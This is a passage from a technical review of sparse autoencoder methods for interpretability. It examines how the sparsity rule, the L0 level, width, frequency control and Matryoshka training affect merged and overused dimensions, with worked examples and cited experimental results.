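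Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this. If a code is limited to fewer directions per input than a feature has dimensions, the number of directions it needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. They also prove that the usual penalty on the sum of the code's values pushes training towards splitting features in this way. Their design uses blocks and adjusts the number of dimensions in each. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, it reduced splitting and feature absorption while matching or exceeding standard autoencoders, with about half as much training data.

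Fel and colleagues first tested their blocks on artificial data made by adding together known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for single TopK dimensions and 99% for the best possible method. This comparison favours blocks because the data has the structure they assume, so the results from DINOv3 are stronger evidence. Codes made of blocks described DINOv3's activations more compactly than codes made of single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions.

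Both sets of experiments deal with concepts that spread over several dimensions, a separate issue from concepts that are present on most inputs. A block for patch position would still fire on every patch and use one of the $k$ places each time, though a reader could see all the position information together.

Signed values can raise the maximum activation frequency. Suppose two opposite dimensions each fire on half of all tokens, and a new code replaces them with one dimension that can be positive or negative. L0 and the information in the code stay the same, but the maximum frequency rises from 0.5 to 1. Moving the dimension from the sparse code to the dense part $a$ would lower the maximum again without changing the signal. A fair comparison of such codes must therefore count the dense part as well as the sparse one, as Delisle and Tan did when they gave up one active dimension to compensate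 for the bypass.

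## The view that overused dimensions are merged concepts

The third explanation for overused dimensions is that each one combines several concepts. In this view, a code merges concepts when it has too few dimensions for the data, or when the wrong number of dimensions can fire on each input, because merging then lowers the reconstruction error. The merged dimension may fire whenever any of its concepts is present.

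### Two concepts and one dimension

Suppose concept $b$, such as "animal", is present on 20% of inputs, and concept $a$, such as "dog", is present on 10%, always together with $b$. Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the code has a single dimension. For simplicity, the example has no centring vector or sparsity penalty.

If the dimension has a decoder direction $v$ of length 1, its best value on an input $x$ is $v \cdot x$, which leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (v \cdot x)^2$. The average error is therefore

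$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - v^\top M v, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $M$ holds the frequencies of $a$ and $b$, and the other two entries hold the share of inputs that contain both. The first term is fixed at 0.3, so the best direction maximizes $v^\top M v$, which makes it the top eigenvector of $M$. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 0.3\lambda + 0.01 = 0$, and the larger one is 0.262. Its eigenvector is proportional to $(0.1,\ 0.162)$, or $(0.53,\ 0.85)$ after scaling to length 1.

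The best single direction is thus a mixture of both concepts. It leaves an error of 0.038, compared with 0.1 for the direction of $b$ alone, so training pushes strongly toward merging them.

However, this merged dimension is not overused. It fires on exactly the inputs that contain $b$, so its activation frequency is 20% and its F1 for $b$ is 1. The fault is in the decoder direction, and counting firings cannot detect it. Adding that direction to a model's activations to bring up animals will also bring up dogs.

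Merging raises the activation frequency only if the concepts sometimes occur separately. If $a$ and $b$ were independent, they would occur together on 2% of inputs, and the best direction would be $(0.19,\ 0.98)$. The dimension would then also fire faintly on inputs with $a$ alone, raising its frequency from 20% to 28%. But each of those extra firings would reduce the error by only 0.036, so an L0 penalty with $\lambda$ above 0.036 would outweigh the reduction. Merging has a larger benefit when only one dimension is available for many concepts. In the earlier example with ten independent concepts, a dimension that merges them all reduces the error by 0.19 and fires on 65% of inputs, while a dimension that follows one of them reduces the error by 0.10.

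### Hedging and absorption

If the code has a second dimension, the obvious solution is to use one dimension for each concept, but another solution reconstructs the data equally well with fewer firings. In this second solution, one dimension represents $b$ and fires only when $a$ is absent. The other fires when $a$ is present, and its decoder direction is the sum of both concepts' directions.

| Code | Error | L0 | Maximum activation frequency |
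|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, for $b$ | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| One dimension, merged | 0.038 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Two dimensions, one per concept | 0 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Two dimensions, with $a$'s absorbing $b$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The code in the last row shows feature absorption. Any positive L0 penalty favours it over the correct code, because it has the same error and a lower L0. The dimension for $b$ misses half of its cases, so its F1 falls to 0.67. The maximum activation frequency also falls, from 20% to 10%, which would look like an improvement if it were the only metric.

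*Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, distinguishes feature hedging from absorption. Hedging mixes correlated concepts because the code has too few resources to represent them separately. Absorption mixes a general concept into more specific ones because this makes the code sparser. The single merged dimension in the table is a case of hedging.

The researchers tested the effect of width on artificial data with 50 concepts, using an autoencoder with 25 dimensions. The concepts had different frequencies, and the researchers expected the narrow code to learn the 25 most common ones. An average input contains 7.6 of those 25. An L0 near 7.6 gave the cleanest dimensions, but these still contained components of the rarer concepts that had no dimension of their own, as the hedging account predicts.

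### When L0 does not match the data

A code can be wide enough and still merge concepts if too few dimensions can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first showed this with five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two concepts on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest scores across a whole batch, so the average L0 (the number of dimensions that fire per input) need not be a whole number.

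With an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five concepts exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the dimensions for the other four concepts each took on part of the fifth concept's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component of that direction instead, and when there was no correlation, they took on none of it. Below an L0 of 1.7, the dimensions barely resembled the true concepts.

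The paper's proof covers two concepts and two dimensions, with only one dimension able to fire on each input. Its worked example has the same structure as the one above, with every frequency multiplied by four. Separate directions for the two concepts give an expected error of 0.4. Turning one dimension towards the other concept can reduce this to about 0.15, and the absorbed code in the table would reduce it to zero. The paper also proves that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. This explains why training moved away from it in the experiment.

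A larger test used 50 concepts with frequencies from 5% to 34.5%, of which an average input contained 11. The two possible errors had different effects:

- With an L0 of 5, every dimension mixed concepts, and those for the most common concepts suffered most. The autoencoder's squared error was 2.73, while the true concept directions gave 4.88 at the same L0.
- With an L0 of 18, the autoencoder also learned mixtures, but many dimensions remained correct.

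Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower curve. The first result undermines this method, because a researcher using it at an L0 of 5 would reject the correct dictionary.

Too low an L0 was also harder to correct than too high an L0. When training began with an L0 of 20 and moved gradually to 11, the autoencoder recovered the true concepts. When it began at 2, many dimensions were still wrong at the end. This is probably because mixing concepts lowers the error at low L0, which makes the mixtures stable, but has no comparable benefit at high L0.

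*Sparse but Wrong* does not report how often each learned dimension fires, but L0 is the sum of these frequencies. The average input contains 11 concepts. If every dimension stands for a different concept, a code with an L0 of 18 has at least seven surplus firings per input on average, so precision across all firings is at most 61%. A code with an L0 of 5 misses at least six of the 11 concepts on average, so recall is at most 45%. Too high an L0 therefore directly causes excess firing, whereas too low an L0 corrupts the directions but reduces the average frequency, so it explains merging better than overuse.

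Two other sets of experiments on artificial data also link excess firing to a high L0. Bhalla and colleagues trained 512-dimension codes on mixtures of known curved shapes and varied L0, the number of active dimensions. The codes captured the shapes best with about four active dimensions. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared dimensions, and with many more, redundant dimensions fired at each point and became less specific.

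Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse codes on five clusters of points that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. In ReLU and JumpReLU codes with a high L0, some dimensions fired across several clusters, which did not happen in sparser codes. TopK codes use the same $k$ for every input, and they explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of directions. A $k$ of 8 was enough for the simplest cluster but too low for the others, so a single sparsity level can suit some concepts but not others.

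The same may be true of language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained codes with 32,768 dimensions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then tested how well a few dimensions could predict labelled properties in more than 100 tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200, while many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. At an L0 of 750, some dimensions in the Gemma codes seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU codes did much better than BatchTopK codes at high L0, perhaps because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each dimension, while BatchTopK uses one for all.

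Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so this evidence is indirect. As a guide to choosing L0, the two researchers propose the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when many dimensions contain pieces of the same concepts. On artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In one layer of Gemma, however, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

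### When the encoder cannot separate the concepts

Concepts can also merge in a code with plenty of dimensions and a suitable L0. With two-dimensional data, a ReLU or JumpReLU dimension fires on everything to one side of a straight line. If one cluster of points lies near the origin and other clusters surround it, no straight line separates the central cluster from all the others.

Hindupur and colleagues built such data and trained autoencoders with 128 dimensions on it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU dimensions had an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 for one that a line could not. A dimension that fires on exactly three equally common clusters has an F1 of 0.5 for each. The autoencoders could reconstruct all the clusters without giving any of them its own dimension, because any point in a plane is a combination of the same few directions.

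Their alternative, SpaDE, stores a reference point for each dimension and measures the squared distance from the input to that point. It then converts the distances into a sparse code in which only the nearest points have positive values. The best SpaDE dimensions had an F1 of 1 for both clusters. In a test on DINOv2 with ten image classes, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes had many dimensions that fired together across classes, and SpaDE had few.

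The DINOv2 comparison is weaker evidence of merging than the cluster comparison, because photographs of churches and of petrol pumps can both contain sky, and a dimension for sky should fire on both. Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another, and they warn that SpaDE can also become too specialised.

### Matching a dimension's frequency to its concept

If one sparsity level cannot suit every concept, training could control how often each dimension fires. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA). It is based on the observation, called neuron resonance in the paper, that a dimension learns a concept reliably when its activation frequency lies in a band around the concept's own frequency.

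They found the band using artificial data in which every input contains three concepts. During training they held all dimensions near a chosen frequency $p$, and afterwards they counted how many concepts had a dimension with nearly the same direction. If $f$ is the frequency of a concept and $d$ is the number of entries in an activation vector, the band is approximately

$$f \;\lesssim\; p \;\lesssim\; \min\{\sqrt{f},\; d f\},$$

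ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With few entries and many concepts, the directions overlap heavily and $p$ has to be close to $f$. With more entries the band widens, but only upwards.

Chen and colleagues' formula suggests a wide band for most concepts, although they expect the band to be narrow in real models. In a model with 1,536 entries per vector, such as one they tested, $df$ is the smaller of the two limits only for concepts rarer than about one token in 2.4 million. For a concept present on one token in 10,000, the band runs from 0.01% to 1%. At the upper end, the dimension fires a hundred times as often as the concept occurs, so its precision cannot exceed 1%. The concept would still count as recovered in the experiment, which compares directions rather than firings.

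The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the dimensions into equal groups, ten by default. Give each group a target frequency, with each target a fixed fraction of the one before, for example from 10% down to 0.01%.
2. Scale every input to length 1 and train the weights on reconstruction error alone. Keep the offsets in $b_{\text{enc}}$ fixed during these steps.
3. For each dimension, record the share of inputs that give it a positive score, and its largest score.
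4. After every 50 training steps, find the dimensions that fire more often than their group's target. Lower the offset of each by 1% of its largest score, but never below −1.
5. Find the dimensions that almost never fire. Raise the offset of each by 1% of the average largest score in its group, but never above 0.
6. Clear the records and continue training.

If a dimension has a target of 10%, fires on 30% of inputs and has a largest score of 0.6, step 4 lowers its offset by 0.006. The step repeats until the dimension fires on no more than 10% of inputs or the offset reaches −1. A dimension that fires on 1% of inputs gets no correction, even if its target is 10%. The targets are therefore ceilings, and GBA differs from a uniform cap because its ceilings vary by group.

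The highest target is also not a strict ceiling. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) explain that some concepts may be more common than the highest target. Without a lower limit on the offset, step 4 would keep lowering it for such a concept's dimension until the dimension stopped firing. A limit of −1 allows the dimension to stay above its target, and in their experiments several dimensions fired on more than 10% of tokens.

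### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm, with one group and one target frequency, recovers every concept with high probability. For the main theorem, they assume that the concept directions are random, every input contains exactly $s$ concepts with equal strength, and every set of $s$ concepts is equally likely. Most work on autoencoders offers no guarantee that training will find the true concepts.

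But these assumptions exclude the situation that produces merging in the two-concept example, where one concept is half as common as the other and never occurs without it. In the theorem's data, all concepts are equally common and no two occur together more often than chance would predict. The theorem therefore shows that frequency control can separate concepts whose directions overlap by chance, but not that it prevents hedging or absorption.

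The required width is also large, growing roughly as $n\,p^{-s}$ for $n$ concepts, where $s$ is the number of concepts per input and $p$ is the target frequency. At a target frequency of 10%, this is about 1,000 dimensions per concept with three concepts per input, and about 10,000 with four.

### Results, and the contrast with a uniform cap

In one test on artificial data with 128 concepts, half of the inputs contained three concepts each and the other half contained 20. A concept counted as recovered if its learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the true one. TopK recovered 98% of the concepts with $k = 20$ but 24% with $k = 30$. GBA recovered all of them when its targets covered a wide range, but 4% when the targets were badly chosen. The comparison did not include a $k$ below 20, although the average input contained only 11.5 concepts. In another test, half of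 the concepts were common and half were rare. GBA with four groups clearly outperformed GBA with one group when the rare concepts were less than about 30% as frequent as the common ones.

The main experiments on language models used Qwen2.5-1.5B and codes with about 66,000 dimensions. GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK at the same L0, and better than an autoencoder with the standard L1 penalty. It also did better than the one-group version at every layer tested.

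That last comparison is the closest thing to a test of a uniform frequency limit, such as the cutoff of about 10% that Smith and colleagues had in mind. Chen and colleagues recommend a highest target of 50% and found that lowering it to 5% worsened reconstruction because it hindered the recovery of common concepts. A uniform limit also restricts how well a dimension can match a common concept. If a concept is present on 40% of inputs and its dimension can fire on at most 10%, recall cannot exceed 0.25 and F1 cannot exceed 0.4.

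However, a merged dimension can meet a high target just as well as a dimension for one common concept can, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. The context-binding dimensions in Gemma would also meet such a target.

Consistency between training runs is only limited evidence for GBA. Among the 10% of dimensions with the highest peak activation, 3.7% matched a dimension in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 3.2% for TopK. Among all dimensions, the figures were 0.37% and 0.32%. The advantage held across six runs, but by this measure hardly any dimensions were reproducible with either method. Codes trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those trained with GBA for most selections of dimensions.

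### Matryoshka training as a remedy for absorption

Matryoshka training, which DeepMind combined with a frequency penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*, addresses absorption more directly. It adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested parts of the code:

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \dots, n\}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{pre}} - \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j \Big\|_2^2,$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of dimension $j$. Because of the first term, the earliest dimensions cannot leave a general concept to the more specific ones that come later.

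Suppose animals are present on 20% of inputs, each showing one of ten equally common species, and the animal direction and ten species directions are all perpendicular. A correct code has one dimension for animals and ten for species. In the absorbed code, ten dimensions each represent a species together with the animal direction, and no dimension represents animals in general. Both codes reconstruct the data perfectly, but the absorbed code has half the L0.

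If the first dimension must also reconstruct the data alone, the correct code uses the animal dimension and leaves an error of 0.2. In the absorbed code, the first dimension covers only one species and leaves an error of 0.36. This extra error of 0.16 outweighs the absorbed code's L0 saving of $0.2\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.8.

| | Correct code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
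| Error of the full code | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the first dimension alone | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Maximum activation frequency | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Quadratic frequency penalty, $\nu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.84 | 0.24 |

Matryoshka training prevents absorption, which raises the maximum activation frequency tenfold in this example. The frequent dimension is correct, since animals are present on a fifth of the inputs. The quadratic frequency penalty triples the advantage of the absorbed code, from $0.2\lambda$ to $0.6\lambda$, and Matryoshka training then favours the correct code only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.27.

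Matryoshka training can also encourage hedging, because the first part of its code has very few dimensions. The best single direction for the animal data is the average of all the animal inputs, which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the pure animal direction. In the two-concept example, which covers only dogs and other animals, the similarity drops to 0.85. A longer first part reduces the tendency to hedge because fewer concepts have to share a dimension.

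Chen and colleagues used tests from *SAEBench* to compare GBA with six public autoencoders for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, including a Matryoshka autoencoder. A lower absorption score is better.

| Method | L0 | Absorption score | Share of dimensions not dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBA | 309 | 0.004 | 97% |
| Matryoshka | 338 | 0.016 | 83% |
| TopK | 334 | 0.027 | 87% |
| BatchTopK | 339 | 0.035 | 77% |
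| JumpReLU | 305 | 0.042 | 71% |
| Gated | 409 | 0.070 | 92% |
| Standard ReLU | 469 | 0.136 | 74% |

Matryoshka had the lowest absorption score of the six public autoencoders, and GBA's was lower still. This may be partly because GBA has no sparsity penalty that absorption could reduce. But GBA did worse on a test of whether removing a few dimensions affects one labelled property without disturbing others, scoring 0.18 against 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.27 for BatchTopK.

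The comparison does not include activation frequencies, so it cannot show how either method affects overuse in Gemma. For Matryoshka training, the best available evidence is that the early dimensions in *Gemma Scope 2* fire frequently, which is consistent with the animal example.

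## How the sparsity rule and sparsity level affect overuse

Group Bias Adaptation and the quadratic frequency penalty act directly on activation frequencies. Most autoencoders have no such control. How often their busiest dimensions fire depends on choices made for other reasons: the rule that sets entries of the code to zero, the target L0, the number of dimensions and the length of training.

### What a firing costs under each rule

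Considered in isolation, a dimension with a decoder direction of length 1 leaves a squared error of $s^2$ if it is inactive when an activation vector extends a distance $s$ along that direction. The penalty for removing that error depends on the sparsity rule.

With ReLU and an L1 penalty, a dimension fires when its encoder score is positive, and each firing costs $\lambda$ times its value $z$. The value that minimises $(s-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $s - \lambda/2$, so firing pays off once $s$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and every value comes out too small by $\lambda/2$. Averaged over inputs, the penalty on dimension $j$ is

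$$\lambda\, p_j\, m_j,$$

where $p_j$ is its activation frequency and $m_j$ its mean value when it fires. A dimension that fires both often and strongly is therefore expensive.

A JumpReLU dimension trained with an L0 penalty keeps its full value $s$ and adds $\lambda$ to the loss each time it fires, however strongly it fires. Firing lowers the total loss once $s^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. TopK has no such penalty, so the only drawback of firing is that the dimension takes one of the $k$ places from the next dimension in the ranking.

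The table uses $\lambda = 2$ for L1 and $\lambda = 1$ for L0, so that under both penalties firing lowers the total loss only when the strength is above 1.

| Rule | Value and penalty at $s = 1.5$ | Value and penalty at $s = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.5, penalty 1 | 4, penalty 8 |
| JumpReLU with L0 | 1.5, penalty 1 | 5, penalty 1 |
| TopK | 1.5, no penalty | 5, no penalty |

With a penalty coefficient of 1, a dimension that fires at strength 5 on half of all tokens adds 2.5 to the average loss under L1, 0.5 under L0 and nothing under TopK.

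The L1 penalty does not stop such a dimension from firing, because firing at strength 5 still lowers the total loss from 25 to 9. But it strongly favours representing the same signal with a smaller penalty. If every activation vector has a component of 5 along one direction, training can move that component into the centring vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, which carries no penalty. This lowers the loss by 8 per input under L1 and by only 1 under L0. Under TopK it frees one of the $k$ places, which helps little when $k$ is large.

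ReLU can also raise firing frequencies. *Jumping Ahead* points out that an encoder score is often slightly positive even when the concept is absent, so the dimension fires faintly. Lowering the dimension's offset removes these false firings but also shrinks the correct values. A JumpReLU threshold removes the false firings without changing the correct values.

A Gated autoencoder applies its L1 penalty to the gate score, which decides whether a dimension fires, and not to the separate score for its value. An auxiliary loss trains the gate scores to reconstruct the input by themselves, which stops them from shrinking to zero. A dimension that fires often and strongly still incurs a large penalty, but the penalty does not shrink its output value. With shared encoder weights, Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders can compute the same functions, so differences in how often their dimensions fire must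 come from training.

BatchTopK ranks the scores of a whole batch together. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the batch has two inputs, the first with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the second with scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 8 from the first input and 3 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the batch, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3. This avoids weak firings that TopK keeps only to reach $k$ on each input, but a dimension with large scores on every input can still fire on all of them.

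Sparsemax sets a new threshold for each input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, compute a score $q_j$ for each dimension and output

$$z_j = \max(q_j - \tau,\, 0),$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the values add up to 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.35 and two active dimensions, with values of 0.55 and 0.45. If the top score rises to 2, the threshold becomes 1 and only that dimension fires. Since the values always add up to 1, an L1 penalty on them would be constant and have no effect. A dimension with a consistently high score pays nothing for it and silences its competitors.

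### The comparisons of 2024

In June 2024, Anthropic compared three of these rules, in an informal update that asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

| Rule | L0 | Dimensions above 1% | Dimensions above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

TopK produced the most dimensions that fire on more than 1% of inputs. Its difference in L0 from the other codes cannot explain this, because the TopK code with $k = 20$ had about half the L0 of the ReLU code but four times as many such dimensions. The update describes both TopK and Gated codes as having more dense dimensions than standard ReLU codes. The figures support this at the 0.1% threshold, but at 1% the Gated code had slightly fewer than the ReLU code.

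Anthropic considered dense dimensions a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage. Its researchers had also found them earlier with a tanh penalty, which levels off as a dimension fires more strongly. This fits the argument about penalties, since all these methods weaken the link between how strongly a dimension fires and how much it is penalized. Gated codes fit less well because they also reduce shrinkage, yet few of their dimensions fired on more than 1% of inputs, perhaps because they keep an L1 penalty on the gate.

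*Jumping Ahead* followed in July with a larger comparison at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, measuring frequencies on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. TopK and JumpReLU codes had more dense dimensions than Gated codes at all three layers, but the proportion of dense dimensions fell close to zero in the sparsest codes. JumpReLU codes had about as many dense dimensions as TopK codes, or fewer.

The comparison between Gated and JumpReLU is more informative because the two can compute the same functions. It suggests that the loss affects overuse even when the form of the encoder does not. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the Gated codes also used a different optimisation procedure, and one version restarted dead dimensions during training.

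*Jumping Ahead* raises the possibility that JumpReLU reconstructs better because of its dense dimensions. If so, Gated codes may already reconstruct almost as well as a code without dense dimensions can. The later experiment with the quadratic frequency penalty is partial evidence against this. The penalty removed most dense dimensions and made reconstruction somewhat worse, but the resulting codes still compared favourably with Gated codes.

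### Fixed L0 or fixed reconstruction

Anthropic compared Gated and ReLU codes with nearly equal L0. *Jumping Ahead* instead plots frequent dimensions against the rise in the language model's prediction loss when reconstructed activations replace the original ones. Codes at the same horizontal position therefore raise the loss by the same amount but may differ in L0.

This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose rule A reaches a certain reconstruction quality with an L0 of 40, while rule B needs 70.

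| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions above 1% at L0 = 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Dimensions above 1% at L0 = 70 | 200 | 150 |

Rule B has fewer frequent dimensions than rule A at both L0 values. At equal reconstruction quality, though, the relevant figures are 100 for rule A and 150 for rule B.

Differences in L0 probably also affected the comparison between Gated and JumpReLU codes. Gated codes reconstruct less well at the same L0, so a comparison at equal reconstruction quality pairs them with sparser JumpReLU codes. At the 1% cutoff, Gated codes had about as many frequent dimensions as JumpReLU codes, and considerably more among the most faithful codes. A higher L0 raises the mean frequency and can push many ordinary dimensions past 1%, so part of this difference may come from L0 rather than the sparsity rule. The result at the 10% cutoff is more convincing because Gated codes had fewer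 dense dimensions there, even though their higher L0 would tend to give them more.

The cutoff matters even when L0 is identical. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) introduced a variant of TopK that selects dimensions partly by their estimated effect on the model's output. At an L0 of 32, it had fewer dimensions firing more than 1% of the time than the other codes in the study, but more firing above 10%. Its median frequency was 0.24%, compared with 0.43% for TopK and 1.10% for codes trained to preserve the model's output. Changing how scores are ranked can evidently make the typical dimension more selective while also producing more very dense ones.

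### Sparsemax

Wang and colleagues trained their sparsemax code on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They replaced the usual encoder with a form of attention that compares the activation vector with a stored vector for each of 49,152 concepts. On average, 24 concepts fired per input. They published a histogram of activation frequencies, which is hard to compare with the counts of dense dimensions in earlier work.

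Another of their tests may still bear on overuse. For each image class, they kept only the few dimensions that fired most often on that class and used CLIP to classify images from the resulting reconstruction. A dimension that fires on everything does badly on this test because it can be the most frequent one for every class without helping to distinguish them.

On Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, the single most frequent dimension gave an accuracy of 26% with sparsemax, 7% with BatchTopK ($k = 24$) and 0.99% with TopK ($k = 24$). The 101 classes are equally common, so always giving the same answer would also score 0.99%. One dense dimension that was the most frequent for every dish would explain the TopK score, but so would any other dimension whose reconstruction made CLIP always give the same answer, so the test only hints at overuse. With $k = 32$, TopK scored 8.6%.

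In an ablation on ImageNet, sparsemax had a much larger effect than the attention design. With 50 dimensions per class, a ReLU code reached 35%. Adding attention raised this to 36%, adding sparsemax to an ordinary encoder raised it to 55%, and using both raised it to 60%.

The reconstruction results are weaker evidence. On activations from GPT-2 Small, sparsemax had the lowest error at every width, but Wang and colleagues used default settings for the other rules and did not match L0. With each doubling of the width, the TopK error went from 0.014 to 0.059 to 0.010 to 0.055. A wider code can always copy a narrower one, so these swings suggest that training was unstable.

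### Sparse coding without an encoder

An ordinary encoder scores each dimension separately. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation vector equals the first direction. An encoder whose rows match these directions gives scores of 1 and 0.6, so both dimensions fire. Keeping the second dimension from firing on this input would require an offset of −0.6, which would also reduce its value whenever its own concept is present.

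Choi and colleagues avoid this by solving for all the values together:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1.$$

In the example, the solution is $1-\lambda$ for the first dimension and 0 for the second. The second does not fire because the first leaves too little of the vector unexplained. The method then re-estimates the active values, so the L1 penalty affects which dimensions fire but does not shrink their final values.

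An encoder can cause many unnecessary firings, as Choi and colleagues found with artificial data. In one setting, each input contained 60 of 3,072 concepts on average. A ReLU autoencoder learned nearly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, but 113 of its dimensions fired per input. If each dimension stands for one concept, at most 53% of those firings can be correct. When Choi and colleagues kept the learned directions and solved for the values again, the number of firings per input (L0) fell to about 70, so at most 86% could be correct. The correlation between the learned and true values rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

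So the excess firing in this case came mainly from the encoder rather than from merged directions. But in another setting, recomputing the values gave a higher L0 than the encoder did, and it helped little where the learned directions were poor.

The same study also tested data built so that some concepts are dense. In its most unequal setting, the frequency of the concept ranked $r$ is $\min(1, C/r)$. With 3,072 concepts, $C$ is about 7, so six concepts are present on every input and 69 are present on more than 10%. A correct code for this data would have a maximum activation frequency of 1. The average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.33 for ReLU and 0.76 for TopK, while the method without an encoder recovered them almost perfectly. These averages cover all the concepts, so they do not show how well each method handled the dense ones. The test does show that a good method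 need not produce evenly used dimensions.

Choi and colleagues then trained seven methods on two vision models and two language models at L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128. They measured dead and duplicated dimensions, but not dense ones. On average, 94% of ReLU dimensions were usable, compared with 99% for TopK and nearly 100% for both BatchTopK and the new method. The main problem was duplicates in ReLU codes and dead dimensions in some TopK codes. The new method, which has no encoder, reconstructed inputs about as well as methods with one, but it was slower. For the widest codes on Pythia-160M, training took about 11 times as long per token as with ReLU, and inference about 59 times as long.

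### Sparsity level

Lowering L0 reduces the number of dense dimensions more reliably than any change to the sparsity rule. This is partly because L0 is the sum of all activation frequencies, so fewer than $L_0/t$ dimensions can have a frequency above $t$. With an L0 of 50, for example, fewer than 500 dimensions can fire on more than 10% of inputs.

Because of this bound, some TopK codes meet a published target automatically. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of TopK codes for Llama 3.1 8B, aimed to have less than 2% of a code's dimensions fire on more than 10% of inputs. For its narrower codes, which have 32,768 dimensions, that allows up to 655 such dimensions. With $k = 50$, at most 500 dimensions can fire that often, so every code of this width meets the target, however unevenly it uses its dimensions.

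Competition is the other part of the reason, because under TopK a dimension has to displace another to fire. When $k$ is small, even the lowest selected score is fairly high, so a faint signal that is present on every input is rarely selected. As $k$ grows, lower scores are selected too, and the faint signal is included on most inputs. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 Small, where TopK seemed to suppress the two densest dimensions when their values were low.

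Anthropic's counts are consistent with this account. Raising $k$ from 20 to 50 increased the number of dimensions that fired on more than 1% of tokens almost fivefold. At $k = 100$, dozens of dimensions fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable. The researchers had no such concern about the densest dimensions at $k = 20$, and concluded that the remedy was to aim for sparser codes. *Jumping Ahead* likewise found that dense JumpReLU dimensions became easier to interpret as sparsity increased.

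The fivefold rise could have happened without the firing becoming more uneven. If every frequency grew by a factor of 2.5, every dimension between 0.4% and 1% at $k = 20$ would cross the 1% cutoff. To test whether the firing became more uneven, one would have to compare the number of dimensions above 1% at $k = 50$ with the number above 0.4% at $k = 20$. Anthropic's table doesn't include the 0.4% count. For $k = 20$, it gives only the counts above 1% (54) and above 0.1% (2,855).

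Sparser codes also reconstruct less well, and how much worse depends on the measure. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* tested JumpReLU codes for Qwen3 models at L0 values of 80 and 160. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it generally brought the language model's predictions closer to the original. Explained variance alone can therefore understate the loss from a lower L0. The study does not report activation frequencies, so it does not show how a lower L0 affects overuse. In the *Sparse but Wrong* experiments, lowering L0 too far merged concepts even as it reduced firing.

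### Width

*Llama Scope* found that, with L0 fixed at 50, the whole histogram of firing frequencies shifted lower in its wider codes, as expected when more dimensions share the same number of activations.

Widening a TopK code lowers the mean activation frequency, but the maximum can stay almost constant. Gao and colleagues examined TopK codes of different widths for GPT-2 Small and kept finding the same dense dimensions. The densest fired on about 40% of tokens and responded more and more towards the end of the context. The next fired on about 35% and responded less and less. Others marked the first position or repetition, with frequencies of about 30% and 20% respectively. Extra width evidently does not break up these signals, which agrees with the evidence from Sun and colleagues that some density comes from the model.

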